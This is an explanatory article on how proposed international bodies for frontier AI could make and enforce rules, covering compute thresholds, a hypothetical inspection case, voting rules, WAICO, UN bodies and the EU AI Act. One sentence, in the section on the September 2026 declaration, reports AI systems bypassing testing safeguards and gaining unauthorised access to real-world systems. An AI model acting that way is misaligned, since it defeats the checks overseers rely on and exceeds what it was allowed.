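# Enforcement and rule-making in proposed international bodies for frontier AI

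## What do enforcement and rule-making mean in an international body?

The proposed international bodies for frontier AI are organisations of states that would set limits on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems developers build on them, and would act when someone exceeded those limits. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine ideas for new AI institutions into seven models, from panels that summarise the science to agencies that enforce restrictions. The review leaves open whether such an institution should decide by consensus or by simple majority, and what rules should govern updates to its mandate as AI develops.

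Both questions depend on a distinction between two powers. Rule-making means adopting or changing general rules that bind members in future cases. In an enforcement decision, the body decides in a particular case that someone has broken a rule, or that an inspection, a halt or a sanction must follow. Writers on AI often put the two together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for instance, uses a single category, "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", for setting safety standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the subject into the rules, the institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. Technical checking is best kept separate from both powers, because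 an inspector who measures what a data centre has done is neither making a rule nor deciding a case.

### A training run in Varda

Suppose forty states have ratified, or formally consented to, a treaty that forbids anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform, and 10²⁵ is ten million billion billion. Such a limit is called a compute threshold.

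The treaty sets up four organs, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 has an example of each. Every member sits in the assembly, and in the UN General Assembly each has one vote. A council is small enough to act quickly. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent, and all fifteen must keep a representative at headquarters at all times. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who under the Charter may not take instructions from any government. Judges or arbitrators on a tribunal decide legal disputes, as at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Designs for AI can depart from this pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, with a technical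 body to coordinate restrictions and verification. The council is deliberately small so that few parties have to agree to change the agreement.

In the invented treaty, the assembly sets the figure of 10²⁵. This is rule-making because the figure applies to all forty members and every later run, and is set before anyone has done anything wrong. Choosing the figure is partly guesswork, because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear. Scher and colleagues therefore chose cautious figures. They would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴.

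Two years later a member state, Merrow, suspects that a data centre in another, Varda, is running something too large. Merrow asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit a member can request when it suspects another of a violation, and the council orders the visit. The order is enforcement because it concerns one site and one suspicion. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. The inspectors in Varda find chips that together perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and records of 70 days' continuous work on one model. Seventy days is about 6 million seconds, so the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

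Merrow now brings a complaint, and the tribunal finds that Varda has broken the treaty. The council then orders a halt to the run and tells the other members to stop selling AI chips to Varda until it complies. The finding and the sanction are both enforcement decisions, but they call for different judgments. The tribunal applies an existing rule to past events, while the council decides how to respond and may choose a mild response or none.

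Finally, the assembly lowers the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone. Although one case prompted the change, it is rule-making because it governs future runs everywhere. It does not make Varda's old run any more unlawful. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code of treaty law, a treaty does not normally apply to acts that took place before it came into force for a state. The assembly might have had a good reason to lower the threshold even without the scandal. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by now produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began.

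### What counts as "training"?

The two powers become harder to tell apart if Varda accepts the inspectors' arithmetic but disputes the meaning of "training". Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then refine its skills and behaviour in post-training. Suppose Varda's run consisted of 46 days of pre-training, which used about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24 days of post-training, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. Varda argues that "training" in the treaty means only pre-training, which would make the run legal, while Merrow argues that it means both.

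Both readings are plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on pre-training, partly because the size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk, but warns that substantial danger will likely come from post-training or from inference, which means running existing models. A tribunal would start from the Vienna Convention's general rule of interpretation, which is to read a term in good faith, by its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Varda would rely on the ordinary meaning that engineers had in mind when they negotiated the text, and Merrow would rely on the treaty's purpose.

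If the tribunal sides with Merrow, it settles one dispute, and every other developer can infer how the next is likely to end. A company that splits its computing two to one between pre-training and post-training must then keep pre-training below about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Varda's reading would have allowed up to 10²⁵. For that company, the ruling has the same effect as if the assembly had voted to cut the pre-training limit by a third.

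International courts have rules meant to limit this effect. Under the ICJ's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case, and earlier judgments are a "subsidiary means" of establishing what the law is. But when the court has to interpret a treaty with many members, those outside the case have a right to intervene, and any that do are also bound by the court's interpretation. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members bring trade disputes before panels and an appeal body, tries to limit the effect more directly. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, and members who want an authoritative interpretation can seek one through a separate decision-making process.

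That formula helps less than it might seem to when a text is ambiguous, because both sides will claim that their reading adds nothing and the tribunal still has to pick one.

The European Union already has a rule of this kind. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the most advanced capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines on the Act are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that disagrees with them can argue its case in court, though most will presumably comply. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission can also change the threshold itself by delegated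 act, a legal measure that it adopts under powers the Act gives it. Revising the figure is openly rule-making, but guidance on what compute to count can move the limit just as far, so change through interpretation comes up again wherever a treaty makes formal change difficult.

### Consent, and what "binding" means

A national legislature can bind people who voted against it, but states have no such legislature above them. The UN Charter is based on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and obligations under treaty law therefore depend on consent. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, but it creates no duties for an outside state that has not agreed to them. The Vienna Convention's default rule lets an international conference adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds vote of the states voting, but adoption only settles the wording, and each state still decides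 for itself whether to join.

Amendments, meaning formal changes to a treaty's text, also bind only the states that ratify them, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the assembly's new limit of 10²⁴ is an ordinary amendment and Varda declines to ratify it, Varda remains bound by the old limit of 10²⁵, while neighbours that ratify it are bound by the lower one.

States can, however, consent in advance. Amendments to the United Nations Charter bind all members, including those that voted against, once two thirds of the General Assembly's members have adopted them and two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them. A state accepts this procedure when it joins the UN. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority change its technical annex, the part of a treaty that holds definitions, numbers or procedures, without fresh ratification.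 States would still have consented to the changes, but before knowing what the majority would choose. The ICJ also needs states' consent. It can hear a dispute only if the parties refer it to the court or have accepted the court's jurisdiction beforehand, in a treaty or by a general declaration.

Varda may therefore have consented to be bound by decisions that go against it. A binding decision puts a state under a legal duty to comply, and refusing is a further breach. Varda cannot excuse a refusal by saying that its constitution prevents it from shutting down a private company's data centre, because the Vienna Convention does not allow a party to justify non-performance by its internal law. However, "binding" describes only the state's legal position, and does not mean that anyone is available to carry out the decision by cutting the data centre's power.

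A recommendation is legally weaker than a binding decision, though it can carry political weight. The UN General Assembly may recommend measures on almost any matter within the Charter, and members may decline to follow them. But members have agreed in Article 25 to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. Methods of dispute settlement, in which one member complains about another and a third party helps or rules, also differ in whether the outcome is binding. According to a United Nations handbook on the ICJ, mediation leaves the parties to resolve the dispute themselves with outside help, while arbitration and court proceedings end in a decision that binds them.

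The treaty's text on legal effect determines whether a ruling is binding, so a ruling can be binding even when it is called a recommendation. A WTO panel that finds a violation formally "recommends" that the losing member bring its measure into line with the agreement, but once the Appellate Body's report is adopted, the parties must accept it unconditionally.

International bodies mostly rely on their members to enforce their decisions. If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the winning state can turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures but does not have to. The Council can call on members to cut trade, transport and communications, or it can authorise force, for which the Charter relies on troops that members make available under special agreements. The WTO has a more limited last resort, which is to authorise the winning member to suspend trade concessions it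 owes to the loser. In the Varda case, the tribunal's finding could be fully binding, but enforcing it would still depend on whether the states that make AI chips stop selling them.

### Voting rules

The voting rule determines how much agreement an organ needs before it can do any of this. Suppose a proposal comes before the forty-member assembly, and 26 members support it, 12 oppose it and 2 abstain.

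| Rule | The proposal passes if | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every member votes for it | Fails |
| Consensus | no member present formally objects | Fails if even one of the 12 objects |
| Reverse consensus | at least one member declines to join in stopping it | Passes |
| Simple majority | more than half of the votes cast are in favour | Passes |
| Qualified majority | a required share above one half, such as two thirds, is in favour | Depends on what the share is a share of |
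| Weighted vote | the supporters hold enough votes, with some members having more than others | Depends on the weights |
| Veto | no member with the power to block uses it | Fails if one of the 12 holds a veto and uses it |

Whether a proposal meets a two-thirds rule can depend on how the rule is drafted. Twenty-six votes in favour are 68 per cent of the 38 members who voted for or against, but only 65 per cent of all forty members. The United Nations Charter requires two thirds of members "present and voting" for important General Assembly decisions, and two thirds of all the Assembly's members for amendments to the Charter. A veto normally applies in addition to another voting rule. On non-procedural matters, the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and the concurrence of all five permanent members.

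Consensus requires less active support than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, and many would rather do that than be seen to block it. Reverse consensus, which *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* calls "negative consensus", puts the burden on those who want to block a decision. At the WTO, a panel report that nobody appeals is adopted unless the members agree by consensus not to adopt it, so the state that won the case can secure adoption by objecting to the report's rejection.

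A treaty can use different rules for different decisions, which may suit states that want quick verdicts but slow changes to their obligations. If the Varda treaty adopted tribunal findings by reverse consensus and changed thresholds by consensus, Merrow's support alone would be enough for the finding against Varda to take effect, and Varda could keep the limit at 10²⁵ by objecting to any change.

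## Does any international AI body hold either power today?

As of December 2026, no global body had binding rules on frontier AI to enforce. Governments had set up forums, signed declarations and founded one new organisation. The only detailed plans for thresholds, inspections and tribunals were in unofficial draft treaties and scholars' proposals. The European Union can fine a developer and change a compute threshold, but it is a regional body.

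### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, as Reuters reported in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

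Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has reviewed the agreement's main articles. The agreement creates only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat. Like the assembly in the Varda example, the Council has a quorum of two thirds of all member states. It must first try to reach consensus. If it has exhausted every effort to do so, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so a single objector can delay a decision but cannot block it.

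Fewer than half of the members could decide for the whole organisation. If all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just short of two thirds of 20.) With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and 18 votes would be enough.

Magliveras worries most that the agreement comes into force after only three ratifications. Two members would then make a quorum, and he warns that a single vote in favour could pass a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. Even so, an organisation run by two or three states would have little claim to represent the world.

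China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. A Russian news report, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November as its effective date, but gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting it.

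WAICO's voting rule matters less because the Council has no rules to vote on. Its functions under Article 3, all limited to civilian AI, are to match supply and demand for AI among members, help states build capacity, encourage open-source work, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Aligning national rules is a weaker task than making international ones, and none of the listed functions mentions limits on training.

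Magliveras suggests that WAICO could nevertheless issue binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. This is possible, but the two-thirds rule alone would not make them binding. The agreement would also need a provision obliging members to comply with decisions they voted against, as Article 25 of the United Nations Charter does, and Magliveras identifies none.

He also describes no tribunal, inspection or sanction, and no procedure for settling disputes or amending the agreement. His commentary may leave clauses out, so it is unclear whether the agreement has rules on disputes and amendments. Members can leave by giving at least a year's written notice and paying what they owe. WAICO may also accept money from corporations if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, which could become awkward if WAICO ever had to regulate the same companies.

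### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. A late draft of the founding resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to the non-military domain.

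The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The Panel released a preliminary report there, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a Global Fund for AI (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel can oblige a state to do anything or decide that it has broken a rule, although a scientific report can influence later rules and a pledge can embarrass those who break it.

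This could change a little at the bodies' first review, in 2027 or 2028. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the bodies' creation, as saying that the review could give them "more teeth to start working on norms and principle-building". Even on this hopeful account, they would gain a role in drafting principles but no power to punish anyone.

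According to Magliveras, the UN's current initiatives cannot lead to hard law on AI. That is a fair description of the Panel and the Dialogue, but the General Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it to states for ratification, as it did with a convention on cybercrime in December 2024.

The Security Council could also reach states that stayed outside such a treaty, because it has occasionally used its binding decisions to make general rules. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. If the Council found that some kind of AI development threatened international peace, it could in principle impose a similar duty, and could also order measures against a particular state. It held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. However, either the United States or China, where most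 of the leading developers are based, could veto any binding measure.

### A treaty without a tribunal

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a binding treaty on AI. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) obliges its parties to ensure that the use of AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers much more than frontier AI and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

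Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention must set up its own oversight and report to a Conference of the Parties, where member governments discuss how the convention is working. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the Conference can help them. The convention gives the Council of Europe's court, the European Court of Human Rights, no jurisdiction over disputes about AI. Amending the convention is slow because every party must accept an amendment before it comes into force.

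According to Magliveras, no state had ratified the convention by August 2026. The EU may join as a bloc. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention and sent member governments the treaty text in *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Enough ratifications would bring the convention into force but would not give it a tribunal.

### The declarations of September and November 2026

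Finland and Norway led a more direct attempt to put frontier AI on the international agenda. On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Among other things, they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

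Enforcement is not one of these functions. Setting standards could amount to rule-making, but many international standards are voluntary, and the leaders did not specify whether these would bind anyone or who would vote on them. Enabling verification might mean sending inspectors, or only giving national authorities better tools. Convening states comes closest to responding to a breach, but the text does not cover what the states could decide once they met. In the Varda case, such an institution might detect the run and call a meeting about it, but it would need further powers to order a halt.

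The signatories also asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The call and the WAICO agreement do not simply divide countries into rival camps, since Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both.

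France led the next declaration, which governments, companies and civil society groups signed on 9 November. The official text, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They pledged to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so outsiders can compare them. According to Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, they also committed to early warning systems for serious cyber incidents and losses of control.

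These promises are not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's contents, but that the approach "will never work" without "teeth" and regulators to follow up. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

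The declaration's compliance clause partly supports the criticism. Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The clause repeats an existing duty in countries that already have strict rules and a regulator, and may require little in countries that have neither. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American companies, and the US government is not a signatory. The promised evaluation results could still give a future regulator comparable data to start from.

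### The United States and China

Each of these efforts lacks the United States, China or both, the two countries whose companies lead the field. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on what it called "super intelligence" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, because each side can ask the other what happened. But it has no power to make decisions, and neither government gave the other any right to rule on its conduct.

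The US objects to more than the idea of a global regulator. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement with few concrete safety measures, as Olson recounts in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. The US refused to sign even this, and Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. Britain also refused, but because it found the text too vague on global governance. The US position seems to have held since. In September 2026, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

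A government that rejected a non-binding text for being too restrictive is unlikely to accept binding rulings soon. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that a larger UN role would depend on convincing Washington and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task". China has been more willing to found an organisation, but WAICO as it stands would not require China to limit a training run.

### The European Union's two powers

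The EU holds both powers under its AI Act. A general-purpose model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is legal in the EU, but its provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year sells such a model in Europe, and the Commission suspects that the company has not assessed the model's risks. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can request that the company comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine the company if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it must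 first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for this company is €600 million.

The power to fine has applied since 2 August 2026. The commissioners decide by majority, and no member state votes on the case. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the company loses and refuses to pay, national authorities can collect the money under their ordinary rules for enforcing judgments.

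The Commission changes the threshold by a different procedure, the delegated act. Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Both institutions have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law across the EU.

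Under this procedure, silence counts as agreement, and no single government has a veto. Either the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to change essential parts of the law, such as the maximum fine. Those changes require new legislation, which the Parliament and the Council normally pass by majority votes.

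The EU can therefore change a rule faster than it can finish a contested case. A new threshold can take effect within about six months of adoption, while appeals against a fine can take years. In 2017, for example, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under competition law for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice rejected the company's last appeal only in 2024.

A global AI body could copy these articles word for word and still lack most of what makes them work. EU law applies directly to companies, and national courts in all 27 member states enforce it. The Court of Justice can fine a member state that disobeys a judgment. The members accepted this system and majority voting on most legislation over decades of economic integration. They also share a directly elected parliament that can check the Commission. A new treaty among the United States, China and other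 rivals would begin with none of these things.

The EU's task is also easier in one respect, because American developers want to sell to European customers and the EU can threaten to remove their models from that market. This gives it no power to enter a data centre in Texas or Shanghai and stop a training run, and a developer willing to give up European sales could avoid the Act. The Act also excludes military systems. A global body would have to deal with governments that might be training models for their own security, and a fine or the loss of a market may matter much less to them.

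The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Body or initiative | Who makes rules, and by what vote? | Do the rules bind? | Who can act on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | The Council, by consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those present and voting | No clear power to bind members | No known procedure |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Neither makes rules | No | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | The Council, with nine votes of fifteen and no veto | Yes, if it acts on a threat to peace | The Council, subject to the same vetoes |
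| Council of Europe convention | The parties, who must all accept an amendment | Yes, on states that ratify, once it is in force | Each party at home; between parties, only negotiation or other agreed means |
| Institution in the September call | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; it could convene states |
| Paris declaration | The signatories, by agreement | No | National authorities, under their own laws |
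| US–China dialogue | Neither side can make rules for the other | No | Nobody |
| European Union | The Commission changes the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects; both pass the main law by majority | Yes | The Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |

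## Why would states want fast enforcement but slow rule-making?

The European Union can change its compute threshold faster than it can finish a contested case. For a global body there is an argument for the opposite arrangement, in which the body acts within days on a suspected violation but changes its rules slowly and with every member's agreement. The argument has four premises:

1. Evidence of a violation can vanish quickly.
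2. Members comply only if they expect others to be caught.
3. States accept binding rulings more readily when nobody can impose a new rule on them.
4. Stable rules make rulings predictable.

The first two are reasons for quick enforcement, and the other two are reasons for slow rule-making.

### Acting before a run ends

In the Varda example, the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a 70-day training run passes the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 58. Inspectors who arrive on day 50 find a legal run. Once the run becomes illegal, the council has twelve days to stop it before Varda has a finished model.

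Some of the evidence would survive a delay. A large data centre is hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also considers a plan in which states gather all large clusters of AI chips into data centres with monitoring built into the hardware. Evidence from such a site would not depend on when inspectors arrived. At an undeclared site, however, staff could wipe the logs before inspectors arrived.

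The finished model is a bigger problem than the lost evidence. According to Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if Varda deleted its model, it might have no way to prove to other states that no copy remained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it.

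So speed matters mainly because a completed run is close to irreversible. That calls for a quick halt, but the verdict can come later. The council could order a provisional halt on day 50, and the tribunal could then take six months to decide what the treaty prohibits. If the halt turned out to be a mistake, Varda would have lost some months of computing, and the treaty could provide for compensation.

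### Expecting others to be caught

A government that restrains its own developers while a rival does not may fall behind economically and militarily. Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification, so that each state can be confident its rivals are complying.

Fast enforcement also makes detection a stronger deterrent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government would gain 100 from a forbidden model and lose 150 from the sanctions for training it. If the body acts only after the training run has ended, the government keeps the model even if it is sanctioned, so cheating is unattractive only when the chance of being caught is above two thirds. If the body can stop the run in time, a government that is caught loses the model as well, and the chance of being caught only has to be above 40 per cent. Whatever the exact figures, the body can rely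 on less reliable detection when it can act before the government has gained anything from cheating.

The word "only" in the premise is too strong, because a government that believed a model might kill its own citizens would have a reason to hold back even if its rivals did not. But governments will disagree about how dangerous a particular model is, and Barnett expects the temptation to press ahead to be strongest for models that automate AI research, because their dangers are less obvious. He also warns that states may not admit inspectors to military data centres, a problem that faster voting in the council would not solve.

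### The cost of being outvoted

The link between voting rules and willingness to hand over power has a basis in economic theory. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. "External costs" are the harm that other people's decisions do to someone who did not agree to them. They fall as the required share of votes rises, and reach zero under unanimity because anyone can block a harmful decision. "Decision-making costs" are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, plus the value of bargains that never happen. They rise with the required share, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

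The table applies this to one member of a forty-state body, again with invented figures.

| Share that must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if agreement costs twice as much | Total if agreement costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 40 | 5 | 45 | 50 | **60** |
| Two thirds | 22 | 10 | 32 | **42** | 62 |
| Four fifths | 12 | 18 | **30** | 48 | 84 |
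| All | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 240 |

This member should prefer a four-fifths rule when delay does little harm, but a simple majority when delay does great harm, as it does during a forbidden training run. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that it is rational to use different voting rules for different activities, and that people will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights. For a treaty, this favours a higher voting threshold for new obligations than for urgent enforcement.

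They also argue that, up to a point, people will hand over more activities to a group when its decisions need wider agreement. This generalizes the premise about binding rulings. A government that can block any new limit knows roughly the worst a tribunal can do to it, and may therefore accept the tribunal's rulings as binding. Past that point, agreement becomes so hard to reach that the group can no longer do anything useful, and joining is not worth the trouble.

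Part of the same theory implies that states should accept majority votes on rules more readily than majority votes on enforcement, contrary to the usual pairing. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to fear general laws less than measures that single someone out, because a majority that passes a general law has to live under it too. A compute threshold is general in form, whereas an order to shut down Varda's data centre affects only Varda.

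There are two replies. First, a tribunal has to apply a rule that Varda accepted, so it has less freedom to harm Varda than an assembly writing a new one. Second, a limit on frontier training formally applies to every member, but most have no developer capable of exceeding it. Thirty-eight states could lower the threshold with almost no effect on themselves, and two others would bear the consequences.

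That imbalance also casts doubt on the theory's main assumption, that nobody can predict which side of future votes they will be on. By its own account, the theory has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. The United States and China already know that they will be the main targets of any limit. The UN Charter suggests how such states behave, since the five permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto over amendments while nearly every other country joined without one. The premise that states want fast enforcement but slow rule-making therefore seems most accurate for the states with the most to lose, and a body could probably offer smaller members less protection and still get them to join.

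### Fixed words and changing technology

A company deciding whether to build a data centre wants to know what the tribunal will allow in three years. A fixed text helps it predict this, provided the technology the text describes does not change much. Barnett notes that the sharp distinction between training a model and running it applies to current methods and may blur. Developers already make "reasoning" models more capable by running them for longer. If a future system kept learning while customers used it, a tribunal with an old definition of "training" would have to guess what the drafters would have wanted. Its rulings could be harder to predict than if the assembly had revised the definition.

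A veto over new rules would not stop Varda from losing its case about the meaning of "training" either. Such cases may become more common when negotiations stall, because members then take unsettled questions to court and judges fill the gaps in the rules. Gu (2025), in *Remodel the World Trade Organization*, says this happened in trade.

### How often would consensus succeed?

Suppose a body has *n* members, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that they all accept is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 90 per cent with two members, 46 per cent with 15, and 13 per cent with the forty in Varda's assembly. With 193 members, the number in the United Nations, it is about one in 20,000. For a body of that size to have an even chance of unanimity, each member would need to be 99.6 per cent likely to accept.

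Relaxing the consensus requirement slightly makes agreement much more likely. If the forty-member assembly could overrule two objectors, its chance of success would rise from 13 to 68 per cent. If it needed only four fifths of its members, it would almost never fail. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, explains why real bargaining follows a similar pattern. Its example is towns where a fifth of nearby property owners can block an exception to the planning rules. Getting consent from 80 per cent of the owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because no single owner can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal.

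Governments do not decide independently, however, because they consult allies and many would rather not object alone. If the UN's 193 members voted as ten blocs, each with a 95 per cent chance of accepting, they would reach consensus 60 per cent of the time. Dependence can also make consensus less likely. If 39 members are certain to accept a lower threshold and Varda is certain to refuse, the average chance of acceptance is 97.5 per cent, but consensus is impossible. An AI treaty could easily face this problem, because the states with leading developers would have the strongest reasons to object each time.

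Bargaining changes the result again, since a member that objects is often seeking better terms. The other members might offer Varda a longer transition period, or access to chips, in return for its consent. *The Costs of Decision-Making* argues that rational parties will eventually reach a deal if one exists that benefits them all, because they can still gain from it after each failed attempt. But where everyone's consent is necessary, each member can demand most of the gains for itself, and Buchanan and Tullock expect stubborn members to be rewarded. Agreement is even harder when the members differ greatly from one another. Such groups fear majority rule but find unanimity too difficult to reach, so Buchanan and Tullock advise them to decide fewer things together.

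Consensus still has an advantage, which Gu notes is that members tend to carry out willingly what they have all agreed to. This matters a great deal to a body with no police. He suggests keeping consensus but moving most decisions to a smaller group. The World Bank's 25 executive directors normally decide by consensus, as do the WTO's 166 members. If each member were independently 95 per cent likely to agree, a group of 25 would reach consensus 28 per cent of the time and a group of 166 would do so 0.02 per cent of the time. The council of two founding members that Scher and colleagues propose would do better still, but only if Washington and Beijing were each 95 per cent likely to agree.

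### What a fixed limit permits after three years

The main objection to slow rule-making is that a compute threshold grows weaker while states negotiate, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits what would once have required 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP. With *g* = 3, a model trained within the cap after three years of negotiation could match one that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk today. With *g* = 6, the figure is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

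| Yearly factor *g* | What the cap permits after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until it permits ten times the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 15 months |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 12 months |
| 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 9 months |

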